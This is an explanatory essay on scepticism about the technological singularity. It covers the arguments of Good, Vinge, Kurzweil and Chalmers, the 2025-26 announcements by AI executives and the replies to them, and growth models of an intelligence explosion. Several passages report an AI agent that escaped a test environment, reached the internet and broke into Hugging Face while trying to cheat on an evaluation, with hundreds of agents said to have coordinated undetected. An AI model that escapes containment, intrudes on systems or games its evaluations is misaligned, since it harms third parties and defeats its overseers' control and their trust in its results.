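# Scepticism about the singularity among experts, officials, courts and the public

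## What is the singularity, and what do its doubters deny?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted point at which technology that speeds up its own progress, usually artificial intelligence (AI), advances beyond what people can foresee or control. In the best-known version, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which build still better ones, and people can soon no longer understand or control what happens. Believers disagree about the mechanism, the date and what would happen to people afterwards. Sceptics disagree among themselves at least as much, because the prediction combines several claims and they don't all reject the same ones.

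In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) traced the word "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists borrowed it for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

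### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Most later versions of the singularity argument rest on one made by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

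In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why the process repeats. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any person. M1 is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed M1, it can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than itself. By the same reasoning, M2 can design M3, and so on for as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

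This yields a series of increasingly intelligent machines, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose M2 is ten points better than M1 on some scale, M3 is five points better than M2, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines then improve forever but never get more than twenty points past M1. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains, and Chalmers treats the move from "more intelligent than people" to "far more intelligent than people" as a separate step.

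Good believed such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yet his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasised the loss of foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", and that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that outdid people by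 a similar margin would create a world in which "our models must be discarded". Vinge saw AI as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence; computer networks might also "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress.

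Kurzweil's singularity is a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument starts from the claim that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. His account includes machines that improve their own design, but it culminates in a merger that leaves no distinction between human and machine. He expects growth to remain finite throughout, and thinks only people who stay unenhanced would see a rupture. He dates the singularity to 2045, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs that date largely from extrapolated computing power, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society.

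The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these versions into three schools and observed that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecast for 2099 that extends today's hardware trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can foresee the world after that point. It also contradicts Good's followers, who expect progress to depart from the earlier trend once machines do the designing. Similarly, an objection to one version may not apply to another. Proof that exponential trends always flatten would badly damage Kurzweil's case but not Good's argument about a sequence of machines, because Good did not extrapolate a trend.

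### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but writers disagree about how well it must do that work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, requires work as good as the best human's. So two people can agree about everything present systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

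Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that is superhuman at only one game does not qualify. Chalmers defines it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Genewein and colleagues offer a definition that is closer to a test. A superintelligence would reliably do better on a single problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on it for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

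Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The loop can run through a laboratory of people, AI agents and computers as well as through a single program rewriting its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The improvements must raise the capacity to improve, so more AI involvement in research is not enough to establish the loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a strict criterion, under which each system must help build a successor that is more efficient at making improvements, and these gains must continue down a line of successors. A more efficient system makes the same advance with less work or gets further with the same resources.

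There is no agreed limit on how much humans can help in the loop before it stops counting as recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group that had to stop and ask what its members meant by the term. Recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening if people may still do some steps while AI greatly speeds up the rest, but the standard is much harder to meet if people may only supply hardware and approve proposals.

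### Six claims in one prediction

With these terms in hand, the prediction comes apart into six claims:

1. AI will match people.
2. AI will then improve AI.
3. The improvement will accelerate.
4. It will carry AI far beyond people.
5. This will come soon.
6. It has begun.

A person can deny any one of them and grant the rest.

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, whose objections Chalmers reviews, disputed the claim that AI will match people. They held that no computational machine can reproduce human thought. Someone who agrees with them may still expect AI to become excellent at writing code and running experiments, to use those skills to improve itself, and to far surpass people in most fields while never equalling them in a few. John Searle argued instead that a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour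 alone. He is right to do so for the present purpose, because a machine that could out-design every engineer would start Good's sequence even if it understood nothing.

A doubter may instead deny that AI will improve AI, perhaps because research takes a kind of judgement that machines lack. Superintelligence could still arrive through human effort. Genewein and colleagues list three other routes to it: larger models trained on more data, new kinds of algorithm, and big collectives of AI agents. Progress could also accelerate without AI improving AI. Kurzweil attributes part of the acceleration to larger research budgets, which a technology attracts as it becomes cheaper and more useful.

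*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that the growth of its intelligence would then accelerate. Accelerating growth can be exponential or hyperbolic. In exponential growth, a quantity x rises by a constant percentage (dx/dt = kx) and is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with x. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², in which a quantity that starts at x₀ becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀). Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, but a thousandfold rise needs only 17.9, and the curve has no finite value by month 18.

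Chalmers gives a simple way to produce the second curve. If human-level AI designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and they run on the computers they design, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). Chalmers acknowledges that infinite speed is physically impossible, and his own use of "singularity" requires only Good's explosion. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect friction to bend any real curve into an S, but consider it unknown at what point the curve would bend.

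Whether a loop amplifies itself depends on a threshold. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a related measure, the "recursive reproduction number", and places the start of self-amplifying growth at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably without setting off an explosion. Whether the loop amplifies itself may also depend on which part of the work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Someone who doubts that software alone could produce an explosion might accept one that also involved new chip factories, which would have longer delays.

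Whether improvement accelerates is also a separate question from how far it goes. A loop might speed up for two years and then stall slightly above the best human researchers. Conitzer allows that the process may fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of much the same kind. But slow, steady improvement could go very far if nothing stopped it.

Chalmers accepted the argument but doubted the date. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. The claim that the process has already begun is a separate one, and has been made seriously only more recently. Elon Musk and Sam Altman made it in 2026, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that the point at which AI is improved mainly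 by AI is "slowly arriving", but dismissed the talk of a singularity as nonsense. Those two views are compatible, and someone could even hold that the loop of AI improving AI has begun and that superintelligence is a century away. Saying that the singularity has not happened also does not contradict Good, Vinge or Kurzweil, who were all writing about the future.

Vinge and Kurzweil also made a claim about society, which does not follow from any claim about machines. Conitzer quotes a 2026 post in which the AI company Anthropic said that recursive improvement would not by itself immediately change industry, social organisation or markets. Drug trials would still take years, and elections would still be held on schedule. A person could therefore accept all the technical claims and still expect daily life to change slowly.

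A person can doubt the singularity without flatly denying any of the claims behind it. Someone who gives each of the first five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, gives all five together about 33 per cent. Some doubters expect people to intervene to prevent it. Chalmers qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, so a person who predicts an effective worldwide ban does not contradict his argument.

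### Four ways of dismissing it

People who wave the prediction away do so in four ways, and these commit them to very different things.

Some sceptics call the singularity hypothesis false. They might say, for example, that no machine will ever design its way past human intelligence. This is a stronger claim than saying the prediction is unsupported. They need to give reasons for it, and a single machine that surpassed human intelligence in this way would refute it. Thorstad thinks the evidence is, on balance, against the hypothesis, but says his reasons do not make it physically impossible.

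Others dispute only the timing and call the singularity remote: *It may well happen, but nobody now at school will live to see it.* "Remote" is ambiguous, because a remote possibility can be either far off or unlikely. Chalmers, for example, thought in 2010 that human-level AI was distant but more likely than not within the century. The meaning of such statements also depends on when they were made, since "thirty years away" meant about 2020 in 1990 and means about 2056 in 2026.

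A third response is that the idea is too vague to accept or reject until someone says what would count as a singularity. People who respond this way make no prediction about the future. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained after a talk by Chalmers that Chalmers would not define the levels of AI in his own argument. Chalmers's paper does define them, so the complaint largely fails against the paper. It still has some force, because the definitions rely on Chalmers's simplifying assumption that minds and machines can be ranked by a single quantity called intelligence.

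Finally, an institution may say the matter is outside its remit: *This committee regulates products now on sale and takes no view on machines that do not exist.* That statement describes the committee's job, and it would be true whether its members privately expected a singularity within five years or thought the idea absurd.

Doubters often combine these objections. Marcus criticises the claim that the singularity has arrived as vague, because the executives who announce it never define it. He also calls the claim false, because he finds that the singularity has not occurred under any of several definitions. He says superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, and he doubts that there will ever be one moment that later generations call the singularity. But he does not deny that machines may some day far exceed people, or that they could then be out of control.

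## How did talk of the singularity move from science fiction to company announcements?

The chief executives whom Marcus criticises revived a word that people had associated mostly with science fiction. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a security program that the US National Security Agency built and then abandoned grows by itself, unnoticed, into the first self-aware computer system.

### From rapture to catastrophe

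Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, an essay from about 2014, used that plot to criticise science-fiction writers for not explaining how a machine becomes intelligent. In *The Terminator*, the military computer system Skynet simply "got smart". The essay argued that believers in the singularity left out the same explanation. They offered faster computers and a deadline, but did not say how faster computers would produce a mind. The essay called their belief science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian expectation that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. It did not claim that intelligent machines were impossible.

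Part of its case has aged badly. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, told Popular Science that engineers were not heading towards general AI at all and were only building better specialised systems. Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, could not play chess. Today a single language model can draft contracts, write software and prove theorems, so that ground for doubt has gone. Naam is still a sceptic, but on different grounds. By September 2026 he was arguing that AI research yields diminishing returns, according to the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

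The comparison with religion was already some years old in 2014. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) draws on Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", which described the future imagined by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as a "fantastic paradise". The comparison suits Kurzweil's version best, because it ends with people merging with machines and escaping the limits of their bodies, an outcome that is not part of Good's argument.

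In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a best-seller. He argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The intelligence explosion was central to his concern, but he presented it as a hazard to manage. It was discussed as an "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more. Readers could worry about this risk without sharing Kurzweil's hopes or accepting his date.

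### What the laboratories called it

AI companies generally preferred the term "AGI" to "singularity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind published a five-level scale for measuring progress towards AGI, and in April 2025 it was advertising for a "post-AGI" researcher. The term suits companies because it names a level of ability, so a laboratory can aim at AGI without predicting what will happen afterwards.

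The term "recursive self-improvement", which Yudkowsky popularised, refers to a process instead. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it might soon begin. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). By August 2026, the researcher Lilian Weng had joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

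The newer term, "recursive self-improvement", is still vague. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is when a company's staff and its AI write the code together. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, complains in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that discussion of the subject has become unfocused and extreme. He wants laws to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors, but he objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI as equally alarming, since researchers have long worked that way.

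### The return of the old word

People in Washington began using the term "singularity" again shortly before the AI laboratories did. On 30 May 2025 the think tank Third Way published Sexton (2025), *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo advising policymakers to assume that the singularity was under way or imminent. Sexton concluded that the United States should keep its lead over China.

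In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explained to Fortune readers that people in AI use "takeoff" to mean the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Altman offered more modest evidence than this opening suggested. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers were using AI in their own work. He conceded that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

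Altman never defined "singularity" in the essay, and what he described is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea. Vinge thought superhuman minds would make existing models of the future useless. Altman forecast that systems would produce novel insights in 2026 and robots would do real-world tasks in 2027, and he was confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought the singularity would come "bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine.

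He also changed the image from the centre of a black hole to its edge, the event horizon, from behind which nothing returns. Someone who says that humanity has passed an event horizon is claiming that the process is irreversible, but an irreversible process may still be quite predictable.

Some readers accused Altman of shameless hype, while others thought he was far too reassuring. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade people that all would be well, when by default it would not. Nearly 600,000 people had read Altman's essay by the following April, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

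### 2026: three announcements

Elon Musk went further in January 2026, saying on a podcast, "We have entered the technological singularity," as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. LaPresse (2026) reported that he described it as a point of no return, like an event horizon, at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026), so by his own description the singularity had not yet arrived when he announced it. In early February he saw its beginning in a social network for AI agents, according to Ma's *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026).

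Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose his words with more care. On 19 May he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, he told Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. Asked what he meant, he said that he understood the singularity as "the era that we're in", a definition that would make the claim true of any era. At Stanford in June he made a more specific claim, which the next decade could prove wrong. He said that in ten years people will realise that they were standing in the foothills now (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

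Altman followed on 25 July, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agent was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk wrote that "we are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about that incident and other AI advances.

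When Axios reviewed these statements in August, it defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that standard, which is much less demanding than Vinge's, Altman had a fair case, since AI was already helping to build better AI.

### How well do the rebuttals meet Vinge's definition?

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), two of the university's researchers, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, tested Altman's remark against Vinge's definition of the singularity. They took two features from the definition, machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeated self-improvement, and found neither in present systems.

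On self-improvement, they pointed out that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, are fixed before anyone uses it. Breaking into Hugging Face did not change the weights of the model that did it. People must start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips, to make a better model.

A model therefore does not get smarter while it runs, but the singularity does not require that. In Chalmers's sequence M1 designs M2, and M1 can stay frozen throughout. The program around a frozen model can also change. In 2025 the researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the start-up Sakana AI built the "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It proposes and makes a change, takes a coding test, and stores each working version as a possible starting point for the next change. Kahn reports that after 80 generations its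 score on one benchmark had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The gains persisted when the researchers swapped in a different underlying model, so they came from the rewritten program, not the weights.

Riemer and Peter's claim that people still start every such loop is better supported. Axios likewise noted in August that people were choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computers. This is good evidence that the loop still depended on people in the summer of 2026, though we can infer little from it about how long people will keep those jobs.

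Their other objection is to the word "exceeds". AI already far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they hold that there is no single scale on which one could overtake the other. Yet Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind doesn't need such a scale. Dogs have a better sense of smell than people and bats can navigate in the dark, but people still decide what happens to both. A machine that was better at research and planning could have the same control over people, even if it were very bad at folding laundry. The two objections are also in some tension, because denying that the machine's intelligence is greater assumes that the two can be compared.

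Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on incompetence. He told Live Science that OpenAI had not sealed its test environment properly and that the logs showed only tedious, amateurish hacking. This makes the incident weaker evidence of a singularity, because escaping a poorly sealed environment shows little about an agent's intelligence. But "tedious" may understate what happened. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn, describes hundreds of agents leaving the test environment undetected and coordinating their attack.

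Crowcroft also said that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have long done so with compilers and debuggers. Vinge could have agreed, since he did not use "singularity" to mean ordinary technical progress. The remark is therefore an objection to the looser definition in Axios but not to Vinge's.

Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The Hugging Face agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Vinge did not require independent goals. The shutdown is stronger evidence that the singularity has not arrived, because an AI that its makers can turn off has not escaped human control.

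Marcus makes the same point more broadly, arguing that people could switch AI systems off and that mainly greed stops them. Some of his other tests have little to do with Vinge. He mentions employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired them, and he notes that the "age of abundance" Musk promises has not arrived. Both concern AI's effect on the economy, and superhuman AI could exist for some time before its economic effects appeared.

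Marcus's test of ability is more relevant. It lists ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. That summer he credited current systems with no more than two. AI has since advanced in science. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But excelling at mathematics is still far from surpassing people at nearly everything.

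Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, was blunter. He called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July he had also urged policymakers to ignore "science fiction" and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialised. But every forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, so this can't count against Vinge's prediction in particular. In September Huang declared that AGI had arrived, according to Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. It is consistent to believe in AGI and not in an intelligence explosion, but anyone who does needs to explain why machines with human-level ability would not speed up AI research.

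Most of these rebuttals depend on the assumption that people would notice a singularity, which Bostrom doubts. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week quotes, that someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without feeling anything, even though they can never return. If he is right, the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 is not evidence against Altman's claim, but Altman also could not have known that "this is the moment". Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thought current systems lacked the ability to keep learning, like a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at work.

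His analogy also fits a singularity defined as a point of no return, which might pass unnoticed, better than it fits Vinge's version. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, but he expected the changes that followed to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and people would soon notice them.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, speaking to Live Science, gave another reason to distrust the feeling of living at the turning point. If a capability doubles every year, it will gain 31 times its present level over the next five years, but it gained less than its present level over the past five. The future therefore looks steep and the past flat. This would be true in any year, so the impression is no evidence that the turning point is now. Altman had used the same fact in his essay to reassure readers that progress would feel smooth, but it counts equally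 against his later announcement.

### Marketing, power and prophecy

Critics have also tried to explain why people talk this way, and the simplest explanation is money. Crowcroft says that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic talk nonsense to sustain the hype. Electrek (2026) discussed Musk's announcement alongside falling sales and profits at his car company Tesla, and noted that he had predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna see the idea of conscious machines as a way of selling AI products.

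The media scholar Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that the deeper issue is power. If people come to see general AI as an inevitable stage of evolution, they stop asking who decided to build it and for whose benefit. Talk of the singularity then helps make corporations the highest authority over social life. Davis defines the singularity as the total merger of human minds with technology and attributes the idea to billionaires' wish to escape death. This account fits Kurzweil's vision much better than Good's. But his warning about power doesn't depend on the prediction being false, and it would matter more if a few companies did build superintelligence.

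Thelot develops the religious comparison in most detail, with a six-part pattern: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the researchers who make superintelligence safe are the rescuers. Thelot concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as expressions of ancient anxiety. But the pattern doesn't support that conclusion, because a true warning of disaster can fit it as closely as a false one. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

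The same reply applies to explanations based on money. A speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, but it does affect how much weight the speaker's word deserves. If an executive would announce the singularity whether or not it had come, the announcement is no evidence either way, and listeners have to look at what the machines do. For instance, Hugging Face itself confirmed the break-in that some people called a marketing stunt.

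Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling its shares to the public. Readers have reason to want that evidence, but its absence does not make the finding false.

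Sceptics have interests too. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told investors in September that the security industry was stirring up fear of AI to sell its products: "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He has also suggested that some AI companies want regulations that favour them. His company sells the chips that AI runs on and has won permission to resume some exports to China, so tighter rules would hurt it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* asks whether he is right or "just talking his book". Dismissing speakers because of their interests would rule out Huang as well as Altman, and would not settle the question.

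### The limits of responsible scepticism

By the end of 2026, more careful sceptics had largely stopped arguing about motives. On 22 November, the philosopher Williams (2026) defended what he calls responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is progressing rapidly and does not dismiss it as fancy auto-complete or assume that human abilities rest on something machines could never copy. Williams leans towards this position, partly because believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and he thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

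He sees two limits to it. First, none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the believers may be right, and governments and voters should take that possibility seriously. Second, the best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than believers expect, without giving reason to doubt the overall direction.

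This is a substantial concession, but it falls short of Vinge's prediction, because a singularity differs from ordinary technical progress mainly in speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI will keep improving, and will increasingly help to improve itself, and still reject everything distinctive about the prediction. Williams's argument is stronger as advice about preparation, since even the slower course could leave people living alongside machines that outperform them at much of their work.

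Two days earlier Smith, who counts Vinge as perhaps his favourite science-fiction author, had questioned the focus of the AI safety debate. Almost every discussion of the subject he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion, and he increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. The break-in at Hugging Face gives his view some support, because the AI agents involved did harm without any such explosion, and better security would have helped whether or not one was coming. Still, the speed of improvement determines how much time people have to put such protections in place, and they will prepare differently if they expect to have decades rather than months.

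## What are the main arguments against an intelligence explosion, and how good are they?

An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to keep speeding up as AI takes over more of the research. Sceptics give four main reasons to doubt that it would: ideas become harder to find, research needs computing power as well as thought, intelligence depends on its surroundings, and new technology spreads slowly. A simple growth model helps weigh these reasons because it reduces much of the dispute to the value of a single number.

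### The growth model

Let S stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dS/dt = k·S^(1+a)

where k is a constant. If a is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before.

If a is 0.2 and the first doubling of S takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, the third 0.76, and so on. S grows a thousandfold in 5.8 years, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes only 7.7. If a is −0.3 and the first doubling again takes a year, each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. S still grows without limit, but the thousandfold rise takes 30 years, compared with ten under exponential growth.

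People who expect an explosion are in effect claiming that a is positive, and those who expect diminishing returns to prevail that it is negative. The sign of a determines the long-run outcome but matters much less over a few years. The thousandfold rise takes 8.6 years if a is 0.05 and 11.7 years if it is −0.05, and either would be an enormous upheaval. By the third doubling, each case differs from steady growth by only 7 per cent, which nobody could detect in noisy data.

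In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord derives *a* from two quantities, *λ* (lambda) and *β* (beta). Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by 2^*λ*, where *λ* is at most 1. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a field advances. With a fixed team of human researchers, *a* equals −*β* and progress slows. If AI does the research and *S* measures how efficiently it runs, each doubling of *S* doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can support, and *a* becomes *λ* − *β*.

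Even if a were positive, the infinite series would not occur in practice. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test one system before it can help with the next. Ord proves that if there is a minimum length for this cycle, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. It could still grow faster than any exponential. His result rules out a mathematical singularity, but not the explosion Good described.

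### Diminishing returns to research

Thorstad's best-known objection is that β is positive. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and later catches take longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In chip-making, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, only by putting ever more labour and capital into research.

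But a is negative only if β exceeds λ, not merely if β is positive, and Moore's law is a poor example of that. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of capacity therefore needed roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their number could have doubled each time, far more than the 14 per cent increase needed. Other things would still have held them back. Ord points out that chip-makers also needed more capital, that new factories take time to build, and that physics limits how far chips can improve.

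Thorstad has a better argument against this reply. He points out that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years without making computers 33 million times as intelligent, according to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his paper. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a similar pattern with an equation. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth is barely faster than linear. The post's author finds it very plausible that machine design works like this, though nobody can know for sure.

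These arguments depend heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Ord thinks it is remarkably unclear what S should measure, and many recent models count AI researchers instead of estimating their intelligence, which avoids the problem.

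A commenter on *Summary* uses that approach to give the strongest reply to Thorstad. If the price of a unit of AI research labour falls fast enough, total research can grow hyperbolically even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. The commenter concedes that this would show only that AI could supply orders of magnitude more intellectual work, not that machines would become orders of magnitude smarter than people. The extra work might matter just as much in practice.

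Thorstad also argues that believers carry the burden of proof, since sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim. Chalmers had tried to meet that burden by pointing out that Alan Turing's modest advantage over his peers in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from early computing cannot show how returns behave over many orders of magnitude. The commenter offers a longer record, the hyperbolic growth of the world economy over much of history. Ord cites related work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size.

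Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from that history. A 1960 model extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the world now has a little over eight billion people. So there is a precedent for both sustained acceleration and its end. Population growth slowed largely because richer families had fewer children. Nothing equivalent would obviously slow the copying of a program, although a shortage of chips or electricity could have the same effect.

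In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave another reason to expect diminishing returns. He argued that further progress gets harder as scientists come closer to understanding intelligence, and called this the "complexity brake". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the idea to the AI systems of 2026. It predicts that models will become central to AI development without causing an intelligence explosion, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste. That would make λ low in Ord's terms.

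The weakness in Allen's version has become clearer since 2011, as engineers have made great progress without understanding intelligence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that modern AI gets most of its ability from a simple and poorly understood process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Developers could greatly improve that process without being able to explain what it produces. Allen's brake may therefore slow work on AI safety more than it slows progress in AI's abilities, because much safety work does depend on understanding.

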